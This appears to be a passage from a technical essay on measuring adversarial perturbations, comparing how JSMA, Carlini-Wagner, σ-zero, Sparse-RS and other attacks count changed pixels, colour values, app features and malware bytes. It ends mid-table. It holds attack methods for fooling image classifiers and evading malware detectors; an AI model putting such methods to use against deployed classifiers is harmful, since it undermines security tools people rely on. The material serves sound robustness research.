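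The edits' average of 4.48% is less than a third of the 14.29% threshold below which people in 2015 could read nine digits in ten. Both results can be right because JSMA picks pixels that influence the network, many of which mean nothing to a person, while a human editor can pick the pixels that lengthen a stroke or close a loop. The edits also needed fewer changes than the 63 pixels separating Goodfellow's closest pair of real digits from different classes, presumably because an edited digit doesn't have to match any real one. The 14.29% threshold therefore applies to JSMA's changes, and people may misread a digit after other changes of that size.

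If people see a different digit in the altered image, the true class has arguably changed, and a network that changes its answer too may not have made a mistake. A developer who defends a network by training it to keep the same label for every image within some distance of the original may therefore be training it to disagree with people.

The experiments on photographs are less decisive. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, accuracy had fallen to 79% on images that were meant to look harmless, so the limit was probably too generous. Sharif and colleagues took it from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied 0.1 to preprocessed images on a different scale. They chose the L2 distance of 6 themselves because they found no accepted limit. They acknowledge that lower limits might exclude the images that mislead people, though some attacks would then also fail. Because the experiments used labels, they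 did not test whether people could tell that someone had altered an image, and neither did those in 2015.

Sharif and colleagues found no better formula. SSIM gave only 0.36 out of 1 for the horse and its slightly shifted copy, but 0.89 for pictures of two different animals. They recommended that researchers also run tests with people, whatever measure they use.

### A simple measure as a shared test

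A distortion measure can be a poor model of human vision and still be useful for comparing attacks. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, accept that images close in an Lp norm may not look alike, but note that limiting a norm allows reproducible comparisons across attacks and models. Anyone with the two images can calculate the same distance, while a panel of participants costs money and may answer differently next time. The success rates of two attacks can be compared if both are tested on the same network and images with the same limit, whatever a person would see. Carlini and Wagner chose their three measures for a similar reason, since most earlier work had used one of them.

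This is a good defence of Lp norms for ranking attacks. It is weaker for judging a network, because a wrong answer only counts against the network if the altered input still belongs to its original class. The hand-edited digits show that even limiting changes to 5% of pixels doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same.

### Trading count against size in current attacks

A shared test still has to fix both the number and the size of changes, because attacks can trade one for the other. Dong and colleagues showed this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their GreedyFool attack uses the gradient to add pixels until the label changes, then removes any unnecessary ones. When each pixel value could change by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, the median number of changed pixels was 222.5. The median fell to 41 with a limit of 100, and to 27 with no limit. The attack always succeeded,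 so someone who wanted a low L0 count could get one by allowing larger changes.

Shirian and colleagues studied the trade-off in the other direction. They gave attacks a fixed L1 budget and capped how much any single number in the image could change. Without the cap, an attacker with a budget of 4 could change four numbers by the full range. If no number may change by more than 16/255, the attacker has to change at least 64 of them to use the full budget.

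They report the "effective support", L1² / L2², instead of the L0 count. It equals the count when all changes are the same size, as with the two perturbations in the table of four measures (32 and 784), and is lower when sizes vary. Adding 0.001 to each of the 752 pixels that the 32-pixel perturbation left unchanged would raise L0 from 32 to 784, but the effective support only to about 33.5.

They tested 18 combinations of attack, network and image collection, and for each one looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in every case. The median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change fell by 80% and its effective support nearly tripled. The tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97%, which is partly a result of ruling out any cap that kept less than 95%.

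Using less of the budget does not fully explain the spreading. For one attack on ImageNet, Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with almost the same L1 total. The median largest change was 0.0157 with the cap and 0.4569 without it, and the effective support was about 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it. However, the attacker has to plan for the cap. When they made an uncapped perturbation first and trimmed its large changes afterwards, the success rate of one attack was 88 percentage points lower than when it worked within the cap from the start.

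Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p from 1 to 2 in the general formula. In the example with 784 pixels, the 32-pixel change measures smaller than the change to every pixel when p is below about 1.39, and larger when p is above it. To compare attacks of equal strength, Duhme and colleagues set each limit so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They did this for nine networks and four image collections.

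Duhme and colleagues wanted perturbations to be sparse, with most of the change in a few pixels, and also smooth, with neighbouring pixels changing by similar amounts. They rejected L0 as a measure of sparsity because it counts changes too small to see. As p increased, smoothness rose and sparsity generally fell, and the best compromise was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5. Surprisingly, sparsity peaked near 1.3 instead of at 1. They attribute this mainly to using a different algorithm at exactly p = 1, so the peak may be due more to the software than to the norm. They also judged the compromise using formulas for sparsity and smoothness, and did not test what people notice.

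The balance between count and size also depends on how the network was trained. Duhme and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples with p between 1 and 2, and attacks with p near 1 then had to change almost the whole image. Shirian and colleagues found something close to the reverse in networks trained against L∞ perturbations. One of their two attacks could not keep 95% of its success under any cap they tried, although the other could. A plausible explanation is that training a network against either concentrated changes or small changes everywhere pushes attackers toward the other kind. If so, a high L0 count may mean only that the network's training prepared it for attacks that change few pixels.

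## What counts as one feature, and a percentage of what

The number of changed features also depends on what counts as one feature. In MNIST digits, each grey pixel is one number, so Papernot and colleagues could treat the percentage of pixels changed and the percentage of features changed as the same figure. In a colour image, each pixel is three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so the two percentages can differ.

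### Pixels and colour values

A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels by 32, so it has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose an attack changes 30 colour values, each in a different pixel. The distortion is 30 / 1,024 = 2.93% of the pixels, but only 30 / 3,072 = 0.98% of the colour values. If the same 30 changes fall in just ten pixels, both figures are 0.98%. The share of pixels is between one and three times the share of values, but a reader given only the share of values cannot work out the exact share of pixels.

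The JSMA tests in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* were close to this example, since they treated each colour separately. By JSMA's usual formula, a 1% cap on 3,072 values allows 15 rounds of two changes, or 30 values. A reader who took the cap as 1% of pixels would expect at most ten altered pixels, but there could be 30. The same paper describes a random-swap test by the share of "pixels" swapped, although that test also handled the three colours separately. If the swaps fall independently in each colour, moving 26% of the values disturbs about 59% of the pixels.

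Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs, because they see no meaning in a measure that lets an attacker change one colour of a pixel but not the others. They don't elaborate, but anyone who can edit an image file can set all three values as easily as one. JSMA counts each colour value separately, so changing all three colours of one pixel adds 3 to the total. To keep the comparison with JSMA fair, Carlini and Wagner evaluated their attack under both counts.

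Later researchers have not settled on one unit. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts pixels because this tests how failed pixels, or large changes to a small part of an object, affect a model. In *σ-zero* (2024), Cinà, Villani and colleagues count colour values, so each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 modifiable inputs. Counting colour values fits the definition of a feature as one number in the list the classifier receives, but counting pixels is closer to what a person would call one change to a picture.

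Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran the same attack with both units, pixels and colour values. The attack picks k pixels at random and sets each one to an extreme colour. It then repeatedly tries swapping some of them for others, and keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. To count colour values instead, the attack treats the photograph as a grey image with three times as many pixels. The last two columns give the share of test images that the network got wrong under attack, including any it would have got wrong without it.

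| Images and network | k | Wrong, k pixels changed | Wrong, k colour values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 perturbations | 24 | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 perturbations | 24 | 81.0% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG | 50 | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 50 | 95.8% | 88.8% |

A budget of 24 pixels lets the attack change up to 72 values, so it is more generous than a budget of 24 values. The gap is widest for the network trained against L1 perturbations. Changing 24 values by at most 1 each gives an L1 distance of at most 24, which Croce and colleagues say is close to what that network met in training. They call the two budgets "not directly comparable", as the second row illustrates. Someone who read "k = 24" in two papers and missed the difference in units could take two results for the same network as evidence that one network was twice as easy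 to fool as another.

Researchers also have to decide when a value counts as changed. The search that Cinà and colleagues use tends to leave many values with tiny changes that raise the count but do nothing useful, so they reset every change below a threshold to zero. Saving the image as an 8-bit file also removes tiny changes, and Carlini and Wagner round their results to 8-bit values to account for this. A change of 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1 is about a quarter of an 8-bit step, so rounding restores the original value. The count should therefore come from the saved image.

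### The same count in a larger input

Five changed values are 0.64% of the 784 in an MNIST digit, 0.16% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.0033% of the 150,528 in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. Cinà and colleagues needed a median of five changed values on a standard ImageNet network. These percentages differ only because the pictures differ in size, although a distortion of 0.0033% sounds far more alarming than one of 0.64%.

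Carlini and Wagner wrote of their own results that an attacker must change about ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, but a much smaller fraction of the picture, because an ImageNet picture has 114 times as many pixels. In their averages, this depends on the target label. The shares below divide their pixel counts by 784 for MNIST and by 89,401 for ImageNet, since their ImageNet pictures were 299 pixels by 299.

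| Target label | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, share | ImageNet, pixels | ImageNet, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 8.5 | 1.08% | 48 | 0.05% |
| Random | 16 | 2.04% | 410 | 0.46% |
| Hardest | 33 | 4.21% | 5,200 | 5.82% |

For a random target, fooling the ImageNet network requires changing more pixels but a smaller percentage of them. For the hardest target, both the number and the percentage are higher. Part of this must come from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include some very unlikely labels for any given picture.

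Within one collection of equal-sized images, it makes no difference whether distortion is a count or a percentage, because dividing every count by the same number leaves the ranking of attacks unchanged. When image sizes differ, the percentage better shows how much of a picture looks different. Enlarging a digit from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56, by turning each pixel into a block of four, turns 32 changed pixels into 128, but the picture looks the same and the percentage is still 4.08%. The raw count better shows how few inputs can decide the output, or how many separate changes an attacker has to make.

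The raw count is also safer than a percentage when much of the input is empty. Changing 32 pixels alters 4.08% of the original 28-by-28 digit image. If the image is padded with black pixels to 32 by 32, the same change alters only 3.13% of it.

### Features an app could have and features it has

The list of 0s and 1s that describes an Android app is almost all 0s. Grosse and colleagues used 545,333 possible features, and the average malicious app in their collection has 62 of them. If someone adds 15 features to such an app, the distortion is about 0.003% as a share of all possible features (15 / 545,333), but 24% as a share of the features the app already had (15 / 62).

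The smaller figure follows from the 2015 definition, but readers learn very little about the app from it. More than half of the vocabulary consists of network addresses (310,447 entries), most of which appear in only one app. In one test, Grosse and colleagues dropped features that few apps share, which cut the vocabulary to 44,942 entries. The same 15 additions to the app would then be 0.033% of the vocabulary, twelve times the smaller figure.

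If the 14.5% cap from the MNIST image experiment were applied to apps, an attacker could change about 79,000 features, although the largest app in the collection has only 9,661.

Grosse and colleagues avoided this in their Android experiment by setting the budget as a raw count of 20 additions, which they chose based on how many features apps have. The middle half of the malicious apps had between 35 and 83 features, so an average one with 20 more would still be within the normal range. They also reported "distortion" as an average number of added features rather than a percentage.

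Measuring changes as a share of present features also has faults. Fifteen additions are 43% for an app with 35 features but 18% for one with 83, and an app with only ten would reach 150%. Dividing by the number of features present before or after the change keeps the figure at or below 100%, and gives 15 / 77 = 19% for the average app. Still, unlike the share of the vocabulary, the share of present features shows how different the modified app is from the original.

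### Files of different lengths

Some malware classifiers read a program's file directly as a sequence of bytes, instead of using a list of properties. Each byte is one of 256 symbols, and files vary in length. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) explain in *RS-Del* that the usual image distances work poorly for such sequences. Bytes are codes rather than amounts, so adding −0.09 to one is meaningless, and the distances can compare only sequences of equal length.

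Counting the positions where two files differ avoids the problem with codes, because the count depends only on whether two bytes are the same. It still fails when bytes move. Inserting one byte after the first 100 in a 10,000-byte file moves every later byte along by one place. Up to 9,900 of the original 10,000 positions (99%) then hold a different byte, though a few may still match where neighbouring bytes were equal. The last byte of the new file has no counterpart in the original, and the method has no rule for it.

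Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, is 1 in this case. Counting changed positions can overstate the change even when the files have equal lengths. If someone deletes a byte near the start and adds one at the end, nearly every position may differ, while the edit distance is at most 2. Counting changed pixels can overstate the difference between a photograph and a slightly shifted copy for the same reason.

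The edit distance depends on which operations are allowed. With insertions, deletions and substitutions, it is the Levenshtein distance. With only substitutions, it is the number of positions that differ, and it cannot compare files of different lengths. With only insertions and deletions, replacing one byte counts as two edits instead of one. Even the Levenshtein distance can be large for a simple rearrangement, because it has no operation for moving a block. Moving 500 bytes to a distant part of a file can count as 1,000 edits: 500 deletions and 500 insertions.

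For malware, as for images, the count depends on the unit. Huang and colleagues point out that software can group bytes into machine instructions, addresses and other meaningful chunks, and that edits can be counted by chunk instead of by byte. Replacing a five-byte instruction with another then counts as one edit rather than as many as five, much as one changed pixel can count as three changed colour values.

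Files differ in length, so the same number of changed bytes can be a different percentage of each file. In one setting, Huang and colleagues could guarantee that a classifier's label would stay the same under up to a median of 68 byte edits on each of two collections of Windows programs. The median percentage of file size was 0.0262% in one collection and 0.0122% in the other, presumably because the second has larger files.

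An alteration can also change the denominator. If someone appends bytes to a 100,000-byte file, one can divide the number of added bytes by the file's length before or after the change. Some classifiers pad or trim every file to a fixed length, such as 2,000,000 bytes, and one can divide by that length instead.

| Denominator | 10,000 bytes appended | 900,000 bytes appended |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 10% | 900% |
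| Altered length | 9.1% | 90% |
| Fixed input of 2,000,000 bytes | 0.5% | 45% |

Dividing by the altered file's length is the most misleading choice, because the figure can never reach 100% however many bytes an attacker adds. It can also hide changes to the original bytes. If 500 bytes of a 100,000-byte file are changed, the distortion is 0.5%. If the attacker also appends 900,000 bytes, and these are included in the denominator but not counted as changes, the figure drops to 0.05%. The original length is a better denominator, even though it can give percentages above 100, which look odd.

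Averages over files of different lengths also depend on how they are calculated. If an attack changes 100 bytes in a 1,000-byte file and 100 bytes in a 100,000-byte file, the shares are 10% and 0.1%, which average 5.05%. Dividing the total changed bytes by the total bytes gives about 0.2%.

### What to state with a distortion figure

To make a distortion figure readable, researchers need to state the unit, the denominator and how they treated length. For a colour image, the unit is a pixel or a colour value, and the denominator is the number of those in the image. For an app, they should give both the size of the vocabulary and the number of features the app had before the attack. For a file, they should say whether they compared positions or counted edits, which edits they allowed, and whether the denominator is the original length, the altered length or a fixed one. If the classifier trims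 long files, they should say whether they counted changes in the part it removes.

The raw count should come first. A reader can calculate any of these percentages from the count and a denominator, but may not be able to recover the count from a rounded percentage. For example, a distortion of 0.003% in a vocabulary of 545,333 could mean 14 to 19 changed features.

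## Comparing attacks by how few features they change

The number of features an attack changes is only an upper bound on the smallest number that would work, since a better attack may need fewer. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with proving a lower bound, which means showing that no attack can succeed by changing that many features. They describe such proofs as sound but much harder to obtain.

The only obvious way to find the exact minimum is to try every set of pixels. An image of a digit has about 8 × 10⁵⁶ different sets of 32 pixels, and each set needs its own search for pixel values. Cinà and colleagues, citing work from 1997, call the problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the inputs grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Practical attacks all take shortcuts, and comparing how many pixels they change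 on the same images and network shows how good those shortcuts are.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Papernot and colleagues tried two versions of JSMA on MNIST, one that brightens pixels and one that darkens them.

| Version | Success rate | Average distortion, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 97.1% | 4.02% |
| Darkening | 64.7% | 3.62% |

The darkening version changes about three fewer pixels per digit on average, but that average includes only successful attempts. It failed in more than a third of its 9,000 attempts, probably the harder ones.

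If each failure counts as 14.29%, the main experiment's cap, the averages become 4.3% for brightening and 7.4% for darkening. Darkening may not have had an advantage even among the successes. Its 3.62% average may come from the same error that probably affected the other 2015 averages, which was to divide the total distortion of the successes by the number of all attempts. If so, the true average for darkening is 3.62 / 0.647 = 5.6%, higher than the corrected 4.14% for brightening.

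Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening fails more often because it removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. Another likely reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black, leaving few pixels to darken.

The same bias is easier to see in a test by Carlini and Wagner. They compared seven formulas for steering an attack towards its target label, measured the perturbations by L2 distance and averaged over successes only. Two of the formulas gave these results on MNIST:

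| Target label | Reliable formula, success | Distance | Unreliable formula, success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100% | 1.94 | 80% | 4.55 |
| Random | 100% | 3.47 | 44% | 3.22 |
| Hardest | 100% | 6.03 | 18% | 2.93 |

With the reliable formula, the average change grows as targets get harder, as expected, but with the unreliable one it shrinks. This happens because the average leaves out failed attacks, so only the easiest images remain. For a random target, the unreliable formula fails more than half the time, yet its average is smaller than the reliable formula's.

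### The 2015 hardness measure

Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to test which digits are easy to turn into which others. The digits 1, 7 and 9 were easy to change into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy and 1 and 7 were very hard. Pairs with low success rates also tended to have high distortion, so neither measure was enough by itself.

They combined the two in a "hardness" measure for each pair of source digit s and target digit t:

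H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ.

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. In practice, the researcher runs the attack under several caps, from tight to loose. Each cap gives one success rate and one average distortion, and the integral becomes a sum of strips:

H ≈ Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2.

Each strip equals the gain in success rate from one cap to the next, multiplied by the mean of the two distortions. The following example uses invented figures for three pairs of digits and caps of 2%, 6% and 12%.

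| Pair | Success rate at each cap | Average distortion at each cap | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 90%, 100% | 1%, 2%, 2.5% | 0.83 |
| B | 10%, 50%, 100% | 1%, 3%, 6% | 3.05 |
| C | 10%, 30%, 50% | 1%, 3%, 5% | 1.20 |

For pair A, the sum is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.825. Under the 2% cap, the attack succeeds five times as often on pair A as on pair B. The two pairs have the same average distortion, but their hardness values clearly differ.

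The measure wrongly gives pair C a lower hardness than B, even though half of the attempts on C fail under the loosest cap and every attempt on B eventually succeeds. The sum covers only the success rates that the attack reached, so the hardest half of C adds nothing to it. An ordinary average over successes leaves out failures in the same way.

This probably had little effect in 2015. Papernot and colleagues used nine caps on distortion, the highest being 38.3%, and nearly all attempts on their network succeeded well below that level. On a network that resists the attack, the measure could rank the pairs wrongly.

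They also wanted a defender to be able to estimate hardness without running the whole attack. Their "adversarial distance" is 1 minus the share of positive entries in JSMA's first saliency map, so an image with few useful pixels to change is far from the target. This distance predicted hardness well enough in their experiments.

### How a failing attack made a defence look strong

When an attack fails, either the network is hard to fool or the attack is poor. Researchers confused the two in the case of defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. It has four steps:

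1. Train a network, dividing its raw scores by a number T, the "temperature", before converting them into probabilities. A large T makes the probabilities more even.
2. Record this network's probabilities for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

Distillation was meant to make the network's output change more gradually as the input changes. Papernot and colleagues tested it by running JSMA on 100 images with nine targets each, and stopped each attempt after 112 changed features. On MNIST, JSMA succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

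They also reported that the average smallest share of features JSMA had to change on MNIST, taking the easiest target for each image, rose from 1.55% to about 14%. But the attack's limit of 112 pixels is 14.29% of a digit, so the second figure mostly shows that the attack kept reaching that limit. It gives almost no information about how few changes would have been enough.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why JSMA failed. A network trained with its raw scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed. On their MNIST network, the average total size of the raw scores rose from 5.8 to 482. With scores that large, the computer rounds most of the probabilities to exactly 1 or 0 and the gradients to 0. The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues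 had used against distilled networks is computed from these probabilities, so it has no information about which pixels matter.

The version that uses raw scores fails for a different reason. It gives digits with almost no probability as much weight as likely ones. If such a digit's score rises from −100 to −90, its probability stays practically zero, but JSMA may still reject a helpful pixel because of the increase. Distillation makes this weakness much worse by enlarging the scores.

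Carlini and Wagner modified the attack in three small ways. They divided the raw scores by T before computing the probabilities and gradients, scored pixels by a difference instead of a product, and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The modified attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, which is 4.6% of the image's 784 pixels. They report 4.7% because they divided by 768.

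Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The distilled network was easier for this attack to fool, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. They advise anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why, since the reason may be superficial.

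### Starting with every pixel and removing them

JSMA starts with an unchanged image and changes more and more pixels until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts by allowing changes to every pixel, then shrinks the set of pixels it may change.

The attack relies on their L2 attack, which looks for a small straight-line distance by minimising ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ). The function f is the amount by which the target label's raw score falls short of the highest other score, and it is zero once the target leads. The constant c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. The L0 attack then works as follows:

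1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by its entry in the gradient of f. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to success.
3. Reset the pixel that contributed least to its original value and fix it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last perturbation that worked.

When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and just fixed the pixel with the smallest change, their attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels. They describe the set of pixels the full attack finds as minimal but possibly not minimum. The attack fails without the next pixel it tries to remove, but a completely different set might be smaller.

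They compared this attack with both versions of JSMA on the same networks, using 1,000 test images from each collection and no cap on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of changes.

| Images and target label | Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | JSMA, raw scores | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
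| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Every success rate was 100%, except for 98% when JSMA used raw scores on the hardest MNIST targets, so the averages cover almost the same cases and can be compared directly. JSMA changed between 2 and 10 times as many features. Its average of 180 pixels for the hardest MNIST targets is well above the 112 that the 2015 experiment allowed. Under that cap, many of these attempts would have counted as failures, and the average over successes would have been much lower.

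Carlini and Wagner list JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0% because its search required too much computation, so this isn't a test result in the same sense. Each image had 268,203 colour values, and searching all pairs would have taken about 2³⁶ operations per round. They add that JSMA's success rate drops sharply if it considers one value at a time.

The L0 attack changed fewer features than JSMA, but it took 2 to 10 times as long as a version that Carlini and Wagner had sped up. No attack needed more than a few minutes per image.

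The stronger attack also led to different conclusions about two earlier findings. To reach a random target class on MNIST, it had to change an average of 19 pixels for distilled networks and 16 for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15 and 13. The attack always succeeded, so distillation only forced it to change two or three more pixels on average. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the 2015 test on an all-black image, none of the results looked like the target digit. JSMA had produced recognisable digits partly because it changed more pixels than it needed to.

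### σ-zero and a smooth count

Running an L2 attack repeatedly to reduce the number of changed pixels is slow on large images. Gradient descent on the count would be more direct, but the count has no useful gradient because it jumps by 1 when a feature first changes and then stays the same however far the feature moves.

Cinà and colleagues get around this in σ-zero, an untargeted white-box attack that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They replace the count with a smooth approximation:

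smooth count = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged feature adds 0. A change of 0.01 adds about 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 1 adds 0.999. The sum is therefore close to the true count of changed features when features either stay the same or change a lot, and it has a gradient everywhere.

The attack minimises

loss(x + δ) + smooth count / d,

where d is the number of features. While the network still gives the correct label, the loss is 1 plus the lead of the correct label's raw score over the next highest. Once the network gives any wrong label, the loss is 0. The second term is always below 1, so an altered image that fools the network always has a lower total than one that doesn't. This removes the need to search for a constant like c, which Carlini and Wagner's attack has to do for each image.

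σ-zero starts with no changes and runs 1,000 rounds of the following loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the total and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move the features against the gradient, keeping every value between 0 and 1.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ back to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. If the network now gives a wrong label, raise τ slightly, so that fewer changes survive the next round. If the label is still correct, lower τ.
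5. Save the perturbation if it works and has fewer changes than the best so far.

The steps and the adjustments to τ both get smaller over the rounds. In effect, the attack alternates between finding a perturbation that works and reducing it. Unlike JSMA, it can undo a change that has become unnecessary.

When Cinà and colleagues tested the smooth count without the threshold, the attack changed every feature by a little.

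They compared σ-zero with other attacks, including two strong ones, FMN and BBadv. FMN (Fast Minimum Norm) is quick and works for several distance measures. BBadv, a version of an attack by Brendel and Bethge, starts from a different image that the network already mislabels and moves along the boundary between labels towards the original. The table gives the median number of changed colour values and the average time per image.

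| Network | σ-zero | FMN | BBadv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, C1 | 11 (0.73 s) | 26 (0.59 s) | 16 (4.68 s) |
| CIFAR-10, C3 | 32 (0.43 s) | 52 (0.24 s) | 34 (5.28 s) |
| ImageNet, I1 | 5 (1.18 s) | 12 (0.73 s) | 7 (231.67 s) |
| ImageNet, I4 | 23 (5.72 s) | 58 (4.28 s) | 31 (178.06 s) |

I1 is an ordinary network, while the other three were trained to resist attacks. All three attacks eventually succeeded on every image in these tests. σ-zero made the fewest changes on all four networks, but FMN finished sooner on each. BBadv came close on C3, with a median only two changes higher, but it took about 12 times as long as σ-zero there and nearly 200 times as long on I1. The strongest argument for σ-zero is that it finds slightly smaller perturbations than BBadv in roughly the time FMN takes.

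### Comparing success at the same budget

FMN, BBadv and σ-zero all search for the fewest changes that fool the network. Fixed-budget attacks such as Sparse-RS can change up to k features and don't try to change fewer, so their average counts would look worse than σ-zero's even if the attacks were just as good at fooling the network.

The remedy is to compare success rates at the same k. An attack that minimises distortion needs only one run for this, because an image that takes 20 changes counts as a success at every budget of 20 or more. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each k. Cinà and colleagues made these comparisons and let σ-zero stop as soon as it came within the budget. The rivals included PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD, two fixed-budget attacks that follow gradients. These are the success rates on C3:

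| Attack | k = 24 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 38.67% | 73.00% | 98.53% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 36.16% | 70.06% | 98.07% |
| Sparse-RS | 30.87% | 45.65% | 63.26% |
| PGD₀ | 22.99% | 36.20% | 67.54% |

Sparse-RS does better than PGD₀ at budgets of 24 and 50, but worse at 100. Testing at only one budget could therefore rank either attack first, so it is better to compare them over a range of budgets.

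Cinà and colleagues say that σ-zero lost only on one network, C4, where Sparse-PGD did slightly better. But in their results it also lost to Sparse-RS on one MNIST network with a budget of 24, succeeding 98.11% of the time against 98.92% for Sparse-RS. That is impressive for Sparse-RS, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

### Medians that include the failures

For attacks that minimise distortion, Cinà and colleagues report the median number of changed features over all images. They count each failure as infinitely many changes, so an attack can't lower its median by failing on hard images. If it fails on more than half of all images, its median is infinite. This happened to the original Brendel and Bethge attack on C1, where it succeeded 14.70% of the time.

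The same rule would also correct the comparison between JSMA's two versions. With failures at the top of the list, the median for the brightening version falls at about the 51st percentile of its successes. The median for the darkening version falls at about the 77th percentile, among its harder successes.

The median doesn't show how an attack performs on the half of the images above it, so a comparison also needs the success rate. On the CIFAR-10 network C2, FMN and the original Brendel and Bethge attack both had a median of 33 changes, but FMN succeeded on every image, while the other attack failed on 41%.

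Images that the network mislabels before any attack also lower the median, because they count as needing zero changes. If a network mislabels 30% of its unaltered images, the median number of changes over all images is about the 29th percentile for the images it labels correctly. A less accurate network can look easier to fool for this reason alone. Researchers can avoid the problem by attacking only images that the network labels correctly, or by reporting its accuracy alongside the median.

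### Equal effort and the AttackBench score

An attack can also look better because it was allowed to run longer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one pass through the network, either forwards to get its output or backwards to get a gradient. It limits queries rather than rounds because an attack may use two queries per round or restart several times. Its testing program counts the queries itself and stops any attack that exceeds the limit. The program also keeps the best perturbation the attack found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one.

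To score the results, they first put together an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best attack has fooled the network on every image. For each real attack, AttackBench plots the share of images that the network still gets right against the budget, from 0 to ε₀, and measures the area A under the curve. A smaller area means a better attack. The score is

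optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images and A* is the area for the imaginary best attack. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

The area A has a simpler meaning. It equals the average number of changes when any image that the attack can't fool within ε₀ counts as ε₀. The following example uses invented counts for four images that the network labels correctly:

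| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Image 3 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Image 4 | 12 | failed | 12 |
| Average, successes only | 6.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Average, failure counted as 12 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Optimality | 92% | 75% | 100% |

Attack B has the lower average over successes, but attack A has the better optimality score, because B's failure now counts.

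One very hard image can bring the scores closer together. If image 4 had needed 100 changes instead of 12, and the results on the other three images had stayed the same, attack A would have scored 99% and attack B 98%. Small differences between high scores therefore call for some caution.

In AttackBench's L0 ranking, which averages scores over several networks, σ-zero came first with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN was second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3%, and PGD₀ scored 66.7%. The L0 tests covered only six implementations of five attacks and did not include BBadv, Sparse-RS or Sparse-PGD. A score of 98.4% means that the other four attacks seldom beat σ-zero, but the true minimum number of changed features might be lower than anything the five attacks found. Three of the researchers behind AttackBench also helped to create σ-zero, though they have published the program so that others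 can check the ranking.

The tests also confirmed that results depend on the implementation, as they do for JSMA. Two implementations of the same attack scored 90.9% and about 26% on CIFAR-10 under an L1 limit. One of them used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. In the tests by Duhme and colleagues, the algorithm for p = 1 changed more features on most networks than the algorithm for larger p, run at p = 1.01. A paper that names an attack should therefore also identify the implementation it used.

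### Why 32 and 16 do not rank JSMA and σ-zero

On MNIST, the best-known figure for JSMA is 32 changed pixels, and Cinà and colleagues report 16 for σ-zero on one of their networks. It would be easy to conclude that σ-zero needs half as many changes. The two numbers measure different things:

| | JSMA, 32 pixels | σ-zero, 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
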